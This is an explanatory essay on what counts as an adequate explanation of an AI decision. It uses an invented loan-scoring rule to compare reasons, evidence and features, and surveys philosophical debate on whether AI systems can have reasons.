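# What counts as an adequate explanation of an AI decision: reasons, evidence or features

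## What might someone want to know when they ask why an AI system decided as it did?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system produced a particular output, such as a refusal of credit, a ranking of job applicants, or a verdict that some claim is false. The field that develops methods for producing these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Demand for it grew in the 2010s, probably because the public worried about bias in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. By then philosophers of science had argued for decades over what an explanation is, without reaching agreement. Part of the difficulty is that people who ask "why?" can want different things, and an answer that fully meets one request can fail to address another.

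### An invented loan refusal

Suppose a bank uses a small program to screen loan applications. The program takes in three yes/no facts: whether the applicant has a late payment on file, whether the applicant's debt is high, and whether the applicant lives in a postcode that the bank has flagged. Everyone starts with 10 risk points. A late payment adds 20, high debt adds 20 and a flagged postcode adds 10. If late payment and high debt occur together, the program adds a further 20. A total of 50 or more means refusal. Write L, D and P for late payment, debt and postcode, each equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the whole rule fits on one line:

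$$\text{score} = 10 + 20L + 20D + 10P + 20(L \times D)$$

In machine learning, this rule is called a model, a procedure that turns an input into an output. L, D and P are its features, the properties of the input that it uses. Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of applicant.

| Late payment | High debt | Flagged postcode | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 10 | approve |
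| no | no | yes | 20 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 30 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 30 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 40 | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 40 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 70 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 80 | refuse |

The applicant in this story has all three features, scores 80, and asks the bank why it refused. The loan officer gives a reason, which is that the applicant once paid late, and a late payment counts against lending to someone. Philosophers call such a fact a normative reason, as opposed to a motivating reason, which is the consideration a decider actually acted on. The analyst gives evidence (information that makes a claim more or less likely to be true), in this case the payment record and the default rates of past borrowers with similar records. The programmer gives the features that took the score from 10 to 80, which are late payment, high debt and postcode.

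All three replies sound like answers, and all three can be correct, but an error can easily undermine some of them and not others. Suppose the payment record belongs to a different customer with the same name. The programmer's reply is still true, because the program had a "yes" for late payment and added the points. But the loan officer has cited something that never happened, and the analyst is relying on a bad record.

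Or suppose the late payment is real, but the bank had bought a different program, one that refuses everyone from a flagged postcode and has no input for payment history. The late payment still counts against lending, and the record still supports the claim that it happened, but neither affected the output. A late payment with no surviving record would also count against lending, though the bank couldn't show that it happened.

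The postcode added 10 points to the score, so it belongs on any accurate list of what changed it. If borrowers from that postcode have defaulted more often, it may also be decent evidence that the applicant will default. But many people would deny that living there is a good reason to refuse this particular person.

None of this requires the program to have reasons of its own. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, observes that informal discussion of XAI methods often suggests that they reveal a model's reasons, and argues that they don't. The loan officer's reply doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute, since a late payment can count against a loan whatever happens inside the software.

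### Two requests inside one "why"

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished two kinds of "why" question. People ask explanation-seeking questions when they accept that something is so and want to know what accounts for it, such as why the planets move in ellipses. They ask the other kind when they want grounds for believing an assertion. If a forecaster announces that Hurricane Delia will veer out into the Atlantic and a listener asks why that should be so, the listener wants the forecaster's data and may well doubt that the storm will turn. Hempel called these questions "reason-seeking or epistemic", but "justification-seeking" is a less confusing label because "reason" has so many other meanings.

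Hempel thought that an adequate explanation of an event also gives grounds for believing that the event took place, because it shows that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability. But grounds for believing something don't necessarily explain it. Measurements can give excellent grounds for believing that the orientation of the earth's magnetic field varies over the day and over the centuries, without explaining why. *Hempel on Explanation* (2019), a set of reading notes, credits another of his essays with a neater example from astronomy. The red shift in the light of distant galaxies is a ground for inferring that they are receding, but it doesn't explain why they recede. Similarly, the loan applicant's refusal letter is very good evidence that the bank refused, but that evidence doesn't explain why.

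Hempel was more hesitant about a medical case similar to credit scoring. Koplik spots are small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. A doctor who finds them can predict the fever, yet nobody would want to say that the patient ran a fever because of the spots. Hempel didn't regard this as decisive. He suggested that people may object only because they doubt that measles always follows the spots. If it doesn't, there is no true law to explain the fever. Either way, a flagged postcode could help predict default without helping to cause it. The analyst's tables might then justify a belief that the applicant is a risk without explaining why people in that postcode fall behind.

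Hempel's one-way link from explaining something to giving grounds for believing it holds only when both concern the same statement. The scoring rule and the three features explain why the score was 80, so they also give grounds for believing that it was 80. But even a flawless account of the arithmetic gives no grounds for believing that the applicant would have defaulted, or that the bank ought to have refused. An applicant who disputes the decision is asking for grounds of that sort.

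Wesley Salmon (1978), another philosopher of science, suspected that most why-questions may be requests for justification or consolation. His example of a request for justification was a question about unequal pay rises, where the answer is that the woman who got the bigger rise had been earning less than a man doing the same work. His example of a request for consolation was Job. Salmon set such questions aside and warned that mixing them up with requests for scientific explanation causes endless confusion, but a bank can't set them aside.

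### This output, the whole system, or the choice to use it

Even a question that only seeks an explanation must specify what needs explaining. "Why did the program refuse?" and "Why did the program give a score of 80?" have different answers, though they look interchangeable. In the table, both refused applicants have a late payment and high debt, and no other applicant scores above 40. Those two features and the rule therefore fully explain the refusal without the postcode, but the postcode is needed to explain the score of 80.

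Hempel makes the same distinction with a copper rod that somebody heats and stretches at the same time. Either the heating or the stretching is enough to explain why the rod got longer, but neither alone explains by how much. The parallel isn't exact, because the applicant would still have been approved with a late payment alone. A slightly uncomfortable consequence is that a bank could truthfully explain the refusal without mentioning the postcode, and the applicant would never learn that it was in the formula.

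The answer also depends on the comparison the asker has in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* sets out the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory that a why-question always has the form "why this rather than that?" and isn't definite until the alternatives are clear. If the applicant is compared with a neighbour who scored 40 and has the same postcode and the same high debt but no late payment, the late payment explains why the bank refused one rather than the other. If the comparison is with a neighbour who also paid late but has little debt, and who also scored 40, the explanation is the debt. Both explanations are correct, so a bank that gives one of them has chosen a comparison on the applicant's behalf.

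The explanations so far each cover a single output, and XAI researchers call these local explanations. A global explanation covers the system's behaviour over a whole group of inputs, which here would be the full table. It can show facts that an applicant could not work out from one refusal, such as that the postcode never decides a case under this rule.

Someone might also want to know why the bank uses this program, why it flags those postcodes and why it puts the line at 50. More detail about the formula won't answer these questions. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) note that people often use XAI to justify specific decisions, and also to justify using AI at all, on the argument that an explainable system is trustworthy. They find both uses questionable, and they don't think a system has to be explainable for its use to be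 justified. The invented scorecard supports their doubts about XAI as justification, because it is as transparent as a model can be, yet the person who wrote it may have chosen the 20 points arbitrarily.

### Who is asking

A bank could simply tell a rejected applicant that the computer's answer was no. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, compare this reply to telling a child "because I said so". They allow that it may be a reason for the refusal, but it gives no insight into how the refusal came about. In their account, which replies are better depends on who is asking. They offer five replies to the question "why is that car red?", including that it reflects light of certain wavelengths, that someone painted it red, and that the dealer had no other colour in stock. A physics class, a repair shop and a friend of the owner would each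 find a different one helpful. Besold and Uckelman argue that a reason counts as a practical explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and enables the hearer to act in a more informed way. It need not be strictly true, but it must at least approximate the truth.

For the loan, at least four people might ask.

The decision subject, the person the bank is deciding about, wants to know whether the file is correct, what would lead to a different result next time, and whether the treatment was fair. The loan officer who works with the program has to decide today whether to follow its recommendation. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that someone in the officer's position can be responsible for the decision only if an explanation of the system's recommendation is available. Without one,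 the officer has no basis for judging the recommendation.

A developer wants to find faults, and in particular to learn whether the system gets the right answers by a method that will keep working. One image-recognition system from 2017 identified pictures of horses by a copyright tag that happened to accompany them, so it would have passed any test made up of similar pictures. An auditor, who checks the system for a regulator or for the bank itself, cares less about one applicant than about the pattern across thousands, and might ask whether postcode is a proxy for something the law forbids the bank to use.

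These differences cast some doubt on the idea that an approximate explanation is enough. "Late payments, debt and certain postcodes all raise your risk score" is roughly right, and it might satisfy an applicant who only wants the gist. But the auditor would not learn from it that the combination adds an extra 20 points, or that the postcode never changes a decision.

### When nobody wrote the rule

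A person wrote the scorecard, and anyone can read it. Some early AI systems had the same advantage. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, could show which of its hand-coded rules had contributed to a diagnosis.

Most current systems are trained instead. Developers choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and supply past cases, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. A training procedure repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the known results and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Nobody decides that a late payment is worth 20 points. In a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, the influence of a late payment may be spread over thousands of parameters that also carry the influence of everything else in the file. A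 network may also have an enormous number of interactions, whereas the scorecard has only one, the extra 20 points.

The developer can print out every one of the numbers, but they have no labels, and reading them all would not help a person understand the decision. Mattioli and colleagues describe a trade-off. The full model together with its training data might count as a complete explanation, but no one could take it in, and any explanation simple enough for a person to understand has to leave things out and will be only approximately correct. This problem is hard to see in the scorecard because it is small enough to take in whole.

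A language model is a trained model that works on text. Given a passage, it calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is; software picks one, adds it to the passage, and runs the calculation again. A bank could give such a model the application file and ask for a decision with an explanation. It would get back the word "refuse" and probably a fluent paragraph about the late payment, much like the loan officer's. The same word-by-word process produces both the decision and the paragraph, and the paragraph's fluency does not show whether the late payment influenced the decision. The software also often picks words partly at random, so two identical files can get different decisions. If an applicant then asks "why me rather than the other one?", the only answer may be chance. Van Fraassen's theory allows for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it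 with ten people who have untreated syphilis, of whom one develops the complication called paresis by chance, and nothing about that patient explains why the other nine did not.

Trained models are hard to read directly, so most explanations of their decisions are post hoc, or made after the decision. A separate procedure might produce the explanation by altering the input slightly and recording how the output changes. The explanation might also be a language model's reply when someone asks it to explain what it did.

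Any explanation of this kind can be judged on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the process that produced the decision, and separately on its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Suppose the bank writes that it refused the application because of low income. Most readers would find this convincing, since lenders have good reason to worry about income. But the scorecard has no input for income, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. If the bank instead wrote that the applicant's postcode had added 10 points to the score, the explanation would be faithful on that point, but many readers would find it hard to believe that a bank works this way.

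The low-income letter is a rationalisation, a stated reason that supports a decision but did not produce it. As Besold and Uckelman remark, people are good at constructing rationalisations for their own choices, but others don't generally accept them as adequate explanations. Tools for explaining deep networks carry the same risk. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that the opacity of these networks has forced XAI to put readability ahead of completeness and even realism, so its explanations are often easy to read but not faithful to how the network computes its predictions. With the scorecard, anyone can catch the false letter by checking it against one line of arithmetic, but a customer of a bank that uses a deep network can't make such a check.

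## How do reasons, evidence and features differ?

The bank's low-income letter was easy to fault, but a letter can be wrong about why the bank refused even when it cites a true fact that counts against lending. Philosophers worked out how this happens by studying human actions, so it helps to set software aside for now.

### Favouring, motivating and causing

Suppose someone hoovers the house at seven in the morning. The house needs hoovering today and there will be no time later, which counts in favour of doing it now. But the person is doing it to annoy an inconsiderate neighbour with the noise. The person also slept badly, and would have spared the neighbour after a decent night's sleep. The hoovering and the neighbour come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). The bad night is added here as a cause that neither counts in favour of hoovering nor is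 the person's own reason for doing it.

Suppose someone starts hoovering early after a bad night, in order to annoy the neighbour. The fact that the house needs hoovering is a normative reason, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes as "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action. The fact that the noise will annoy the neighbour is the motivating reason, the consideration the person acts on. The bad night is only a cause. It helps explain the early start, but it doesn't count in favour of hoovering, and the person never thought it did.

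One fact can be both a normative and a motivating reason. Jonathan Dancy, another philosopher, treats the two labels as reminders of which question is being discussed. The encyclopedia gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be both a good reason for it and the minister's own reason. A corrupt minister might bring in the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and then reducing obesity is still a good reason for the tax but not the one she acted on.

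The word "because" can introduce reasons, evidence or features. Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, compares Mary saying that she is going to London because John is there with Mary saying that she is going because certain neurons of hers have fired. The grammar is the same, but only the first remark gives her reason for going. The second gives a cause, as a scientist could for anyone.

On the usual view, a normative reason has to be a fact. If the weather will be bad on Sunday, good weather can't be a reason to visit the Isle of Wight that day. Motivating reasons are harder to fit into this view because people act on falsehoods. Othello kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Alvarez holds that reasons for action are always facts, so on her view Othello acts on something that only appears to be a reason. Others allow that his reason can be a false proposition.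 A minority, including Freitag, say that his reason is the belief itself, which is a state of mind.

The loan example requires a way to describe mistakes, whichever of these views one accepts. If a human officer relied on the record of the customer with the same name, "the applicant paid late" would correctly identify what led to the officer's decision, even though the statement is false.

Normative reasons can also be pro tanto, which means that each counts to some extent but other reasons may outweigh it. For example, you have a reason to tell a joke if it is funny and a reason not to if it will embarrass someone. Similarly, a late payment could be a reason to refuse a loan that the bank should still make, perhaps because the applicant has since repaid two larger loans on time. An applicant who hears only about the late payment can't tell whether anyone considered the reasons to approve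 the loan.

### Reasons as evidence

"Counting in favour" is a metaphor, and Scanlon doubts that anyone can replace it with something more basic. John Broome disagrees, and in *Reason fundamentalism and what is wrong with it* he argues against the view that reasons are the fundamental element of normativity (what people ought to do, think or feel). But people who want a definition of reasons don't agree on one.

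Kearns and Star, in *Reasons as Evidence* (2009), propose that a reason to do something is simply evidence that one ought to do it. They measure the strength of evidence by probability. Write O for the claim that a person ought to do some particular thing, E for a piece of evidence in favour of O, and E* for a piece of evidence against it. Then E outweighs E* when

$$\Pr(O \mid E) > \Pr(\text{not-}O \mid E^{*})$$

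that is, when E makes it more probable that the person ought to do the thing than E* makes it that the person ought not to. In one of their examples, someone has promised to meet a friend in two minutes for a philosophical conversation, and then finds another friend in terrible pain with a foot stuck under the wheel of a car. The promise is some evidence that the person ought to leave. The pain is much stronger evidence that the person ought to stay and help, and it is also the stronger reason.

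The proposal is attractive because it explains why reasons come in different strengths, covers reasons for belief as well as action, and makes clear how reasons help people work out what to do.

The best-known objection concerns testimony. If a reliable newspaper reports that people are starving, the report is evidence that a reader ought to give money to a charity such as Oxfam. But it sounds wrong to call the report a reason to give. The reason is that people are starving. Kearns and Star reply that the report may be enough to create an obligation, and suggest that people resist this only because newspapers can be mistaken. They argue that if the risk of error stopped the report from being a reason, the starvation would not be a reason either, since in some remote possible world starving is pleasant and harmless.

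In *Normative Reasons* (2022), Logins finds neither reply convincing. He thinks the first assumes what is in dispute. He answers the second with a case from John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor, in which a hermit in a cave on the other side of the world knows that an apple is poisonous. Nobody can know something false, so the hermit can't be wrong about the apple, but the reason to leave it alone still seems to be the poison rather than the hermit's knowledge. That seems to defeat the second reply, although a determined defender could accept the odd result that the hermit's knowledge is a reason.

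The scorecard's output is similar to the newspaper report. An officer who has found the program reliable can treat a score of 80 as good evidence that the bank should refuse the loan. But an applicant who learns only their score doesn't learn what is wrong with the loan.

A further objection is that two facts can be evidence for each other when only one is a reason for the other. Logins retells Eva Schmidt's story of a student who wakes up so hungover that he has forgotten his biology exam. He finds a note from his father telling him to study, concludes that he ought to study, and then infers that he must have an exam in which he ought to do his best. That he ought to study is good evidence that he ought to do his best, but it isn't a reason to do his best. If anything, the exam gives him a reason to study. *Reasons as Evidence and the Asymmetry Charge* raises a related objection, that evidence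 about what one ought to do and reasons for doing it play different roles in deliberation.

### Reasons as explanations

On Broome's account, as Nebel (2019) describes it, a reason in one sense is a fact that explains why a person ought to do something. To account for reasons that can be outweighed, Broome appeals to a "weighing explanation", in which some considerations play a "for" role and others an "against" role, and the heavier side determines what the person ought to do.

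Broome's account can handle testimony. If a reliable book advises eating cabbage without saying why, the advice may convince a reader, but it doesn't explain why anyone should eat cabbage. The explanation might be that cabbage is good for the digestion, and on this account that is the reason to eat it.

Logins's difficulty is with reasons that are outweighed. He describes someone who broke a leg three weeks ago and ought not to travel to the seaside, even though the weather there is lovely and a friend has offered a free house. The weather and the house are reasons to go. But if every reason is part of a weighing explanation, they also help to explain why the person ought *not* to go. Logins imagines the person saying "I ought not to go to the seaside" and, when asked why, answering "For one thing, the weather is really nice," which sounds like a joke.

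Another version of the explanation view may avoid this problem. In *Why Reasons Are Explanations* (2024), a reply to Logins, Finlay holds that a reason that can be outweighed explains why an action would be good to some degree, relative to some end. The free house explains why the trip would be good for getting a cheap holiday, whether or not the person ought to go. So we don't have to count the house as part of what makes staying at home the right choice.

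Kearns and Star also use the cabbage book to make another objection. The reader can work out what to eat without learning why that is the right choice, so if reasons are explanations, the reader has decided sensibly without using any reasons. Finlay answers that such cases are rare. People usually find out that an option is right by looking at the facts that make it right, such as what cabbage does for the digestion, and those facts also explain why it is right. This is plausible for most everyday choices, but somewhat less so for a loan officer who receives a score and very little else.

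Logins, drawing on Hawthorne and Magidor, explains why reasons don't simply add up like points on a scorecard, even though we talk of weighing them. A person may like pizza and like Nutella but have no reason to order a Nutella pizza. The fact that someone likes dancing is a reason to go to a party, and so is the fact that there will be dancing, but together they don't make a reason twice as strong. The scorecard's points do add up, apart from the one extra term for late payment combined with high debt, because somebody designed it that way. Even if each feature matched a genuine reason, the 20 points for a late payment would only record what the program does with that input, not how strongly a late payment counts against lending.

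### One question or two?

Logins thinks each side has described half of the truth. On his Erotetic view ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"), a normative reason for someone to do A is an appropriate possible answer to the question "Why do A?" The reason exists even if nobody asks the question. If a child is drowning in a pond, that is a reason for a passer-by to jump in, even if the passer-by hasn't noticed.

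A question about why someone ought to do something can be read in two ways. Logins's example is "Why eat soup tonight?", asked about his children. Someone who accepts that they ought to eat the soup may want to know what makes that so, and the answer is then an explanation. If the children are objecting, the answer should be a premise in a good argument that they ought to eat it. This applies Hempel's distinction between seeking an explanation and seeking a justification to questions about what to do. According to Logins, Broome has described the answers to the first reading, and Kearns and Star have described the answers to the second.

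Finlay replies that explanation is enough. He argues that "why" means the same thing in both cases, but people leave out different parts of the question. "Why do A?" can be short for "Why should I do A?" or "Why do you think I should do A?" The second question also asks for an explanation, but of somebody's opinion, so "the experts all agree" can be a good answer to it without explaining anything about A.

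Finlay also challenges Logins on testimony. Logins agrees that the newspaper report isn't a reason to give money, although it could serve as a premise in a good argument for giving. He excludes it by requiring that an answer to a "why" question be "appropriate". Finlay suspects that an answer is appropriate only when it explains something, and that Logins has therefore assumed the explanation view without saying so. Finlay's argument seems stronger, since Logins ties appropriateness only loosely to the aims and assumptions of a conversation.

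An applicant who asks a bank "Why refuse me?" may be asking what makes refusal the right decision or what led the bank to think so. Logins and Finlay disagree about where this ambiguity lies, but on both theories a reply can answer one question without answering the other.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Whether a reason supports a belief or action is separate from whether it moved the person. Logins notes that seeing a partner's car in the driveway is a reason to believe that the partner is at home. Someone could see the car but believe the partner is home only because of a horoscope. This person has good evidence for the belief, but that evidence isn't why they believe it.

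Philosophers call the link between a belief or action and the consideration it actually rests on the basing relation. *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* describes this consideration as the reason "on the basis of which" someone acts or believes.

Basing is harder to define. The person with the hoover might believe that the state of the house and the annoyance to the neighbour both favour an early start, but act on only one of them. Donald Davidson used this possibility in 1963 to argue that motivating reasons cause actions, since it is natural to say that the consideration the person acted on is the one that brought the action about.

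But being a cause isn't enough to make something a motivating reason, or the bad night would be one too. According to an influential view, which Davidson shared, the person must also see the consideration as counting in favor of the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Warren Quinn, of someone who is simply disposed to turn on a radio and sees nothing in favor of doing so. This person doesn't seem to act for a reason. Critics of the view point to people who shout at a household appliance that won't work, apparently without thinking it will do any good.

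Rationalisation is possible because people can have a reason for doing something without acting on it. Freitag mentions in passing that Mary may be insincere, and that her talk of John may be only an excuse to meet up with Joan. John may well be in London, and seeing him may be a good reason to go, as Mary may know. A friend who checked these facts would find nothing wrong, because the only false claim is that John is why she is going.

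A better check is whether Mary would have gone if John had been somewhere else. If not, his being there made a difference. If she would have gone anyway, the excuse looks weak, but it could still be true. She may have wanted to see both of them, and either would have been enough. In that case John was one of her reasons, even though his absence would have changed nothing.

### Back to the refusal

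Suppose the loan file also contains a letter from the applicant's employer confirming that the applicant lost their job last month. The job loss is a reason not to lend, and the letter is good evidence that it happened. But the scorecard has no input for employment, so the job loss had no effect on the score. If the bank explains the program's refusal by citing the job loss, it gives a good reason that the program didn't use.

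If a loan officer read the whole file and would have refused on that ground alone, the bank's statement could be true of the officer but false of the program. A bank that uses both should say which one it is describing. This leaves open whether a program could have a motivating reason of its own.

The postcode has the opposite problem, since it affected the score but may not be a reason to refuse. On Kearns and Star's theory, it is a reason only if it makes it more probable that the bank *ought* to refuse, not just that the applicant will default. Someone who thinks it wrong to judge people by their neighbours' debts can accept that default rates in the area are high but deny that the bank ought to act on them. On an explanation view, the postcode is a reason only if living there is part of what makes refusal right, or at least good in some respect. One can't tell from the printout of the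 score whether the postcode meets either condition.

| Kind of answer | What it claims | What would make it false | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative reason | The applicant paid late, and this counts against lending | There was no late payment, or it doesn't count against lending | Whether the decider took it into account, and whether other reasons outweigh it |
| Motivating reason | The decider refused in the light of the late payment | The decider acted on something else | Whether the payment really was late, and whether it was a good reason |
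| Evidence | The payment record makes it more likely that the applicant paid late | The record has no bearing on this applicant | Whether the decider relied on the record, and whether a late payment should matter |
| Feature | The program used the late-payment input, and it raised the score | The program has no such input, or the input left the score unchanged | Whether the input was correct, and whether it ought to count |

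The sentence "We refused your application because of a late payment" could fit any row of the table except perhaps the third, and an applicant will probably read it in the first, second and fourth senses at once. So if the applicant later discovers that the program had no input for payment history, the bank can reply that late payments do count against lending, which is true but doesn't answer the applicant's question about what led to the refusal.

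## Can an AI system have reasons for its decisions?

A loan officer who refuses an application because of a late payment regards the payment as a reason not to lend. A scorecard might respond to the same payment by adding 20 points to the applicant's risk score. Philosophers disagree about whether this, or anything else a program does, could amount to regarding a fact as a reason. If nothing could, a letter listing "the system's reasons" describes something that doesn't exist, even if every fact in it is correct.

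### Treating a machine as if it had beliefs

Zerilli thinks that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is often all that anyone needs to judge an automated decision. He borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. An observer can predict a chess computer's moves by working out how current flows through its chips (the physical stance), by working from its program code (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and the position of the pieces (the intentional stance). The intentional stance is less exact than the others but takes far less work. The observer ranks the 20 or 30 legal moves from wisest to silliest and predicts that the computer will play one of the top four.

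Zerilli claims that something in a machine can play the role that a belief plays when we make sense of a person, not that machines literally have beliefs. If describing the machine this way makes it easier to predict, we don't have to settle what beliefs really are.

His main example is a network that takes in 80 facts about a prisoner and classes the prisoner as high or low risk for parole. The 80 facts work like beliefs about this prisoner. The patterns the network learned in training work like general beliefs, such as "anyone over 21 whose offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high risk". An observer who knows a few of these beliefs can predict that the network will class a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 as low risk. If one of the general beliefs linked Hispanic heritage to crime, knowing that would be enough to mount a legal case against the score.

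An explanation of this kind must be brief enough for a person to understand. If a council bans tall buildings, residents learn more from hearing that the majority wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities than from seeing scans of the members' brains during the vote. The explanation must also track the system's behaviour closely enough that someone who has it can predict, much better than chance, what the system will do with other inputs, including new ones. Zerilli asks that these predictions be no worse than those people can make from a human official's stated reasons. An explanation that meets both conditions helps someone who already knows what prudent lending or fair sentencing looks like to judge whether a decision was good, but it doesn't show that the decision was good.

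A network that learned to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow, because its training pictures of wolves generally had snow in them and those of huskies didn't. Saying that the network believes snow indicates a wolf explains this briefly. It also lets people predict how the network will classify a husky in the snow and see that its ground for the classification is bad.

The tracking condition is the weak point, because an explanation can predict a system's behaviour while citing something the system never used. Zerilli discusses a model that uses criminal history and age, which both correlate with race, but not race itself. He accepts that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. If everyone the scorecard has refused so far happened to be unemployed, and everyone it approved had a job, "It refuses the unemployed"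 would fit every past decision, even though the program has no input for employment. The tracking condition would expose the mistake only if people checked the explanation against an unusual case, such as an employed applicant with a late payment and high debt.

One piece of Zerilli's evidence is also weaker than he suggests. He cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid as finding that a person's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the output of an American risk tool that used 137 variables. Dressel and Farid actually found that a formula using those two facts predicted *reoffending* about as accurately as the tool did. Two formulas can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individual people, so this finding doesn't show that the two facts predict the tool's output.

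Zerilli asks for more than a belief-style explanation in some cases. Engineers who need to repair a malfunction have to look inside the system. A belief-style explanation may also leave a reviewer baffled. For example, one system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, which is puzzling without knowing that hospitals treat such patients more aggressively. Other odd correlations have no known explanation, so knowing that a system relied on one doesn't tell a reviewer whether it should have. Zerilli also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people should expect deeper explanations from simpler systems, so a bank that uses a one-line scorecard should explain how that line produces its decisions.

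### Reasons as information that plays a role

Baum and colleagues want AI systems to give reason explanations. By reasons they mean motivating reasons, since a system can rely on false information. They loosen the usual requirement that the agent see the reason as favouring the action, so the system doesn't need awareness. On their functional account, a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining the output, so the late payment counts as one of the scorecard's reasons.

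On this account, a good explanation identifies the most relevant information that contributed to the output and the role each item played. Some information counts for or against a recommendation, and some strengthens, weakens or cancels another reason. This distinction is developed through the example of a hiring manager who disagrees with a system's ranking. In the scorecard, a late payment combined with high debt adds an extra 20 points, so each of those facts strengthens the other. A list of the three features would omit this interaction.

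Baum and colleagues see three obstacles to finding such reasons in a neural network. First, the network may contain no reasoning, only something like a skill, just as people can ride a bicycle without following rules they could state. Second, its reasoning may be inaccessible because it is spread across many artificial neurons, the network's small calculating units. Third, people might access the reasoning but find it too complicated to understand, or built from concepts that don't translate into human ones.

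Baum and colleagues argue that explanations of AI decisions can be useful even if they are rough approximations, because explanations of human actions are also rough approximations of something far more complex. If a network reasons, an explanation can approximate its reasoning. Even if it doesn't, its outputs are systematic, so people can still interpret its behaviour from outside, for example by building a simpler system that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar inputs and whose reasons are easy to identify. Baum and colleagues are also willing to call a system a reasoner in a deflationary sense if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions when it has certain information.

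This reply is hard to reconcile with their own demand that an explanation refer to what actually contributed, "and not to confabulations". The rule "refuse anyone with both a late payment and high debt" reproduces all eight of the scorecard's decisions, but it leaves out the postcode, which the scorecard adds in every time. Anyone can spot that difference in a scorecard, but people who build a copy of a large network may be unable to tell whether it uses the same information or only reaches the same answers.

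*The Reasons of AI Systems*, a later paper by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, argues that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons and reasoning. Its premise is that people use AI systems because the systems work so well for them. The earlier paper suggests how working well might show that a system has reasons. Luck can't explain good recommendations across a broad range of situations, so the system must be responding to facts that favour what it recommends. But a smoke alarm also responds reliably to a good reason for leaving a building, and few people would say that the alarm has reasons of its own. A defender of the argument can either accept that the alarm has reasons in some very thin sense or say what a loan program has that the alarm lacks.

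### The case against

Graff argues against both Zerilli and Baum and colleagues. He divides theories of reason explanation into two main families and argues that explainable-AI methods fit neither.

On causal and dispositional views, roughly, a reason explanation cites states of the decider that cause the decision or dispose the decider to make it. Since the reasons are supposed to be *motivating* reasons, these states must somehow amount to an attitude that one thing counts in favour of another. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude.

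Quinn's example of a person with a pointless urge to turn on radios is a hard case for Baum and colleagues. The information that a radio is off helps produce the person's behaviour, and they require little more than that for something to count as a reason. They could consistently insist that the person does have a reason in their loose sense, but this would show how far that sense is from what people mean when they ask a bank for its reasons.

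The scorecard raises the same difficulty. Suppose a charity acquires the program to offer free debt advice and changes one word, so that a score of 50 or more produces "invite" instead of "refuse". The same 20 points for a late payment now count in favour of helping someone. The arithmetic is identical, so the late payment must count against the bank's applicant because of what the bank does with the result. Baum and colleagues could answer that information has its role only within a whole setting, including the output's purpose. That seems fair, but it suggests that the attitude belongs to the bank rather than the program.

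According to the interpretative family, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decider's own perspective. Graff draws two requirements from this. Whoever gives the explanation should be able to accurately answer further normative "why" questions about the decider, and the decider must have concerns and beliefs that other people can recognise. For example, someone might ask why a late payment matters to the loan officer. The answer might be that people who have paid late are more likely to do so again. If they then ask why that matters, the answer might be that the bank is lending other people's savings. Graff argues that black-box models, and the methods designed to explain them, don't meet these requirements.

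The wolf classifier seems to support his view. It treated snow as a sign of a wolf because most of its training pictures of wolves had snow in them. That explains how the classifier learned the association, but it doesn't describe anything that made "wolf" look like a sensible answer from the classifier's point of view.

Zerilli has a partial reply. He concedes that the goals of such systems are close to trivial, since a risk tool aims only to assign risk scores, but he points out that a parole officer's goal could be described just as trivially as doing the job. He also notes that the officer may have ulterior motives, for example because of a secret connection to a prisoner, while a risk tool has none. Having no other aims makes the tool easier to predict, but it also leaves the tool with very little perspective from which a decision could look good or bad.

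For systems that only return a label or a score, then, Graff's argument from the interpretative theories looks right. But it weakens Zerilli's position less than one might expect, because he allows that explanations that don't mention beliefs can be sufficient, provided they are brief and predict well. "Snow in the background pushed the classifier towards 'wolf'" is just as short as the version with beliefs, predicts the same mistakes and exposes the same fault. Graff thinks causal explanations like this one suit these methods better.

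If an AI system cannot have reasons, that is a bigger problem for Baum and colleagues, who want a human decider to weigh the system's reasons against their own. The decider can still weigh the late payment itself as a normative reason. *Justifiability and AI* recommends that justifications of algorithmic decisions give normative reasons instead of motivating ones.

Graff also warns that talk of a system's reasons could create false expectations and perhaps overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. This is a prediction about people, so philosophical analysis alone can't confirm it. But it is plausible, because someone who reads "the system's reason was your late payment" may assume that the system also considered points in the applicant's favor.

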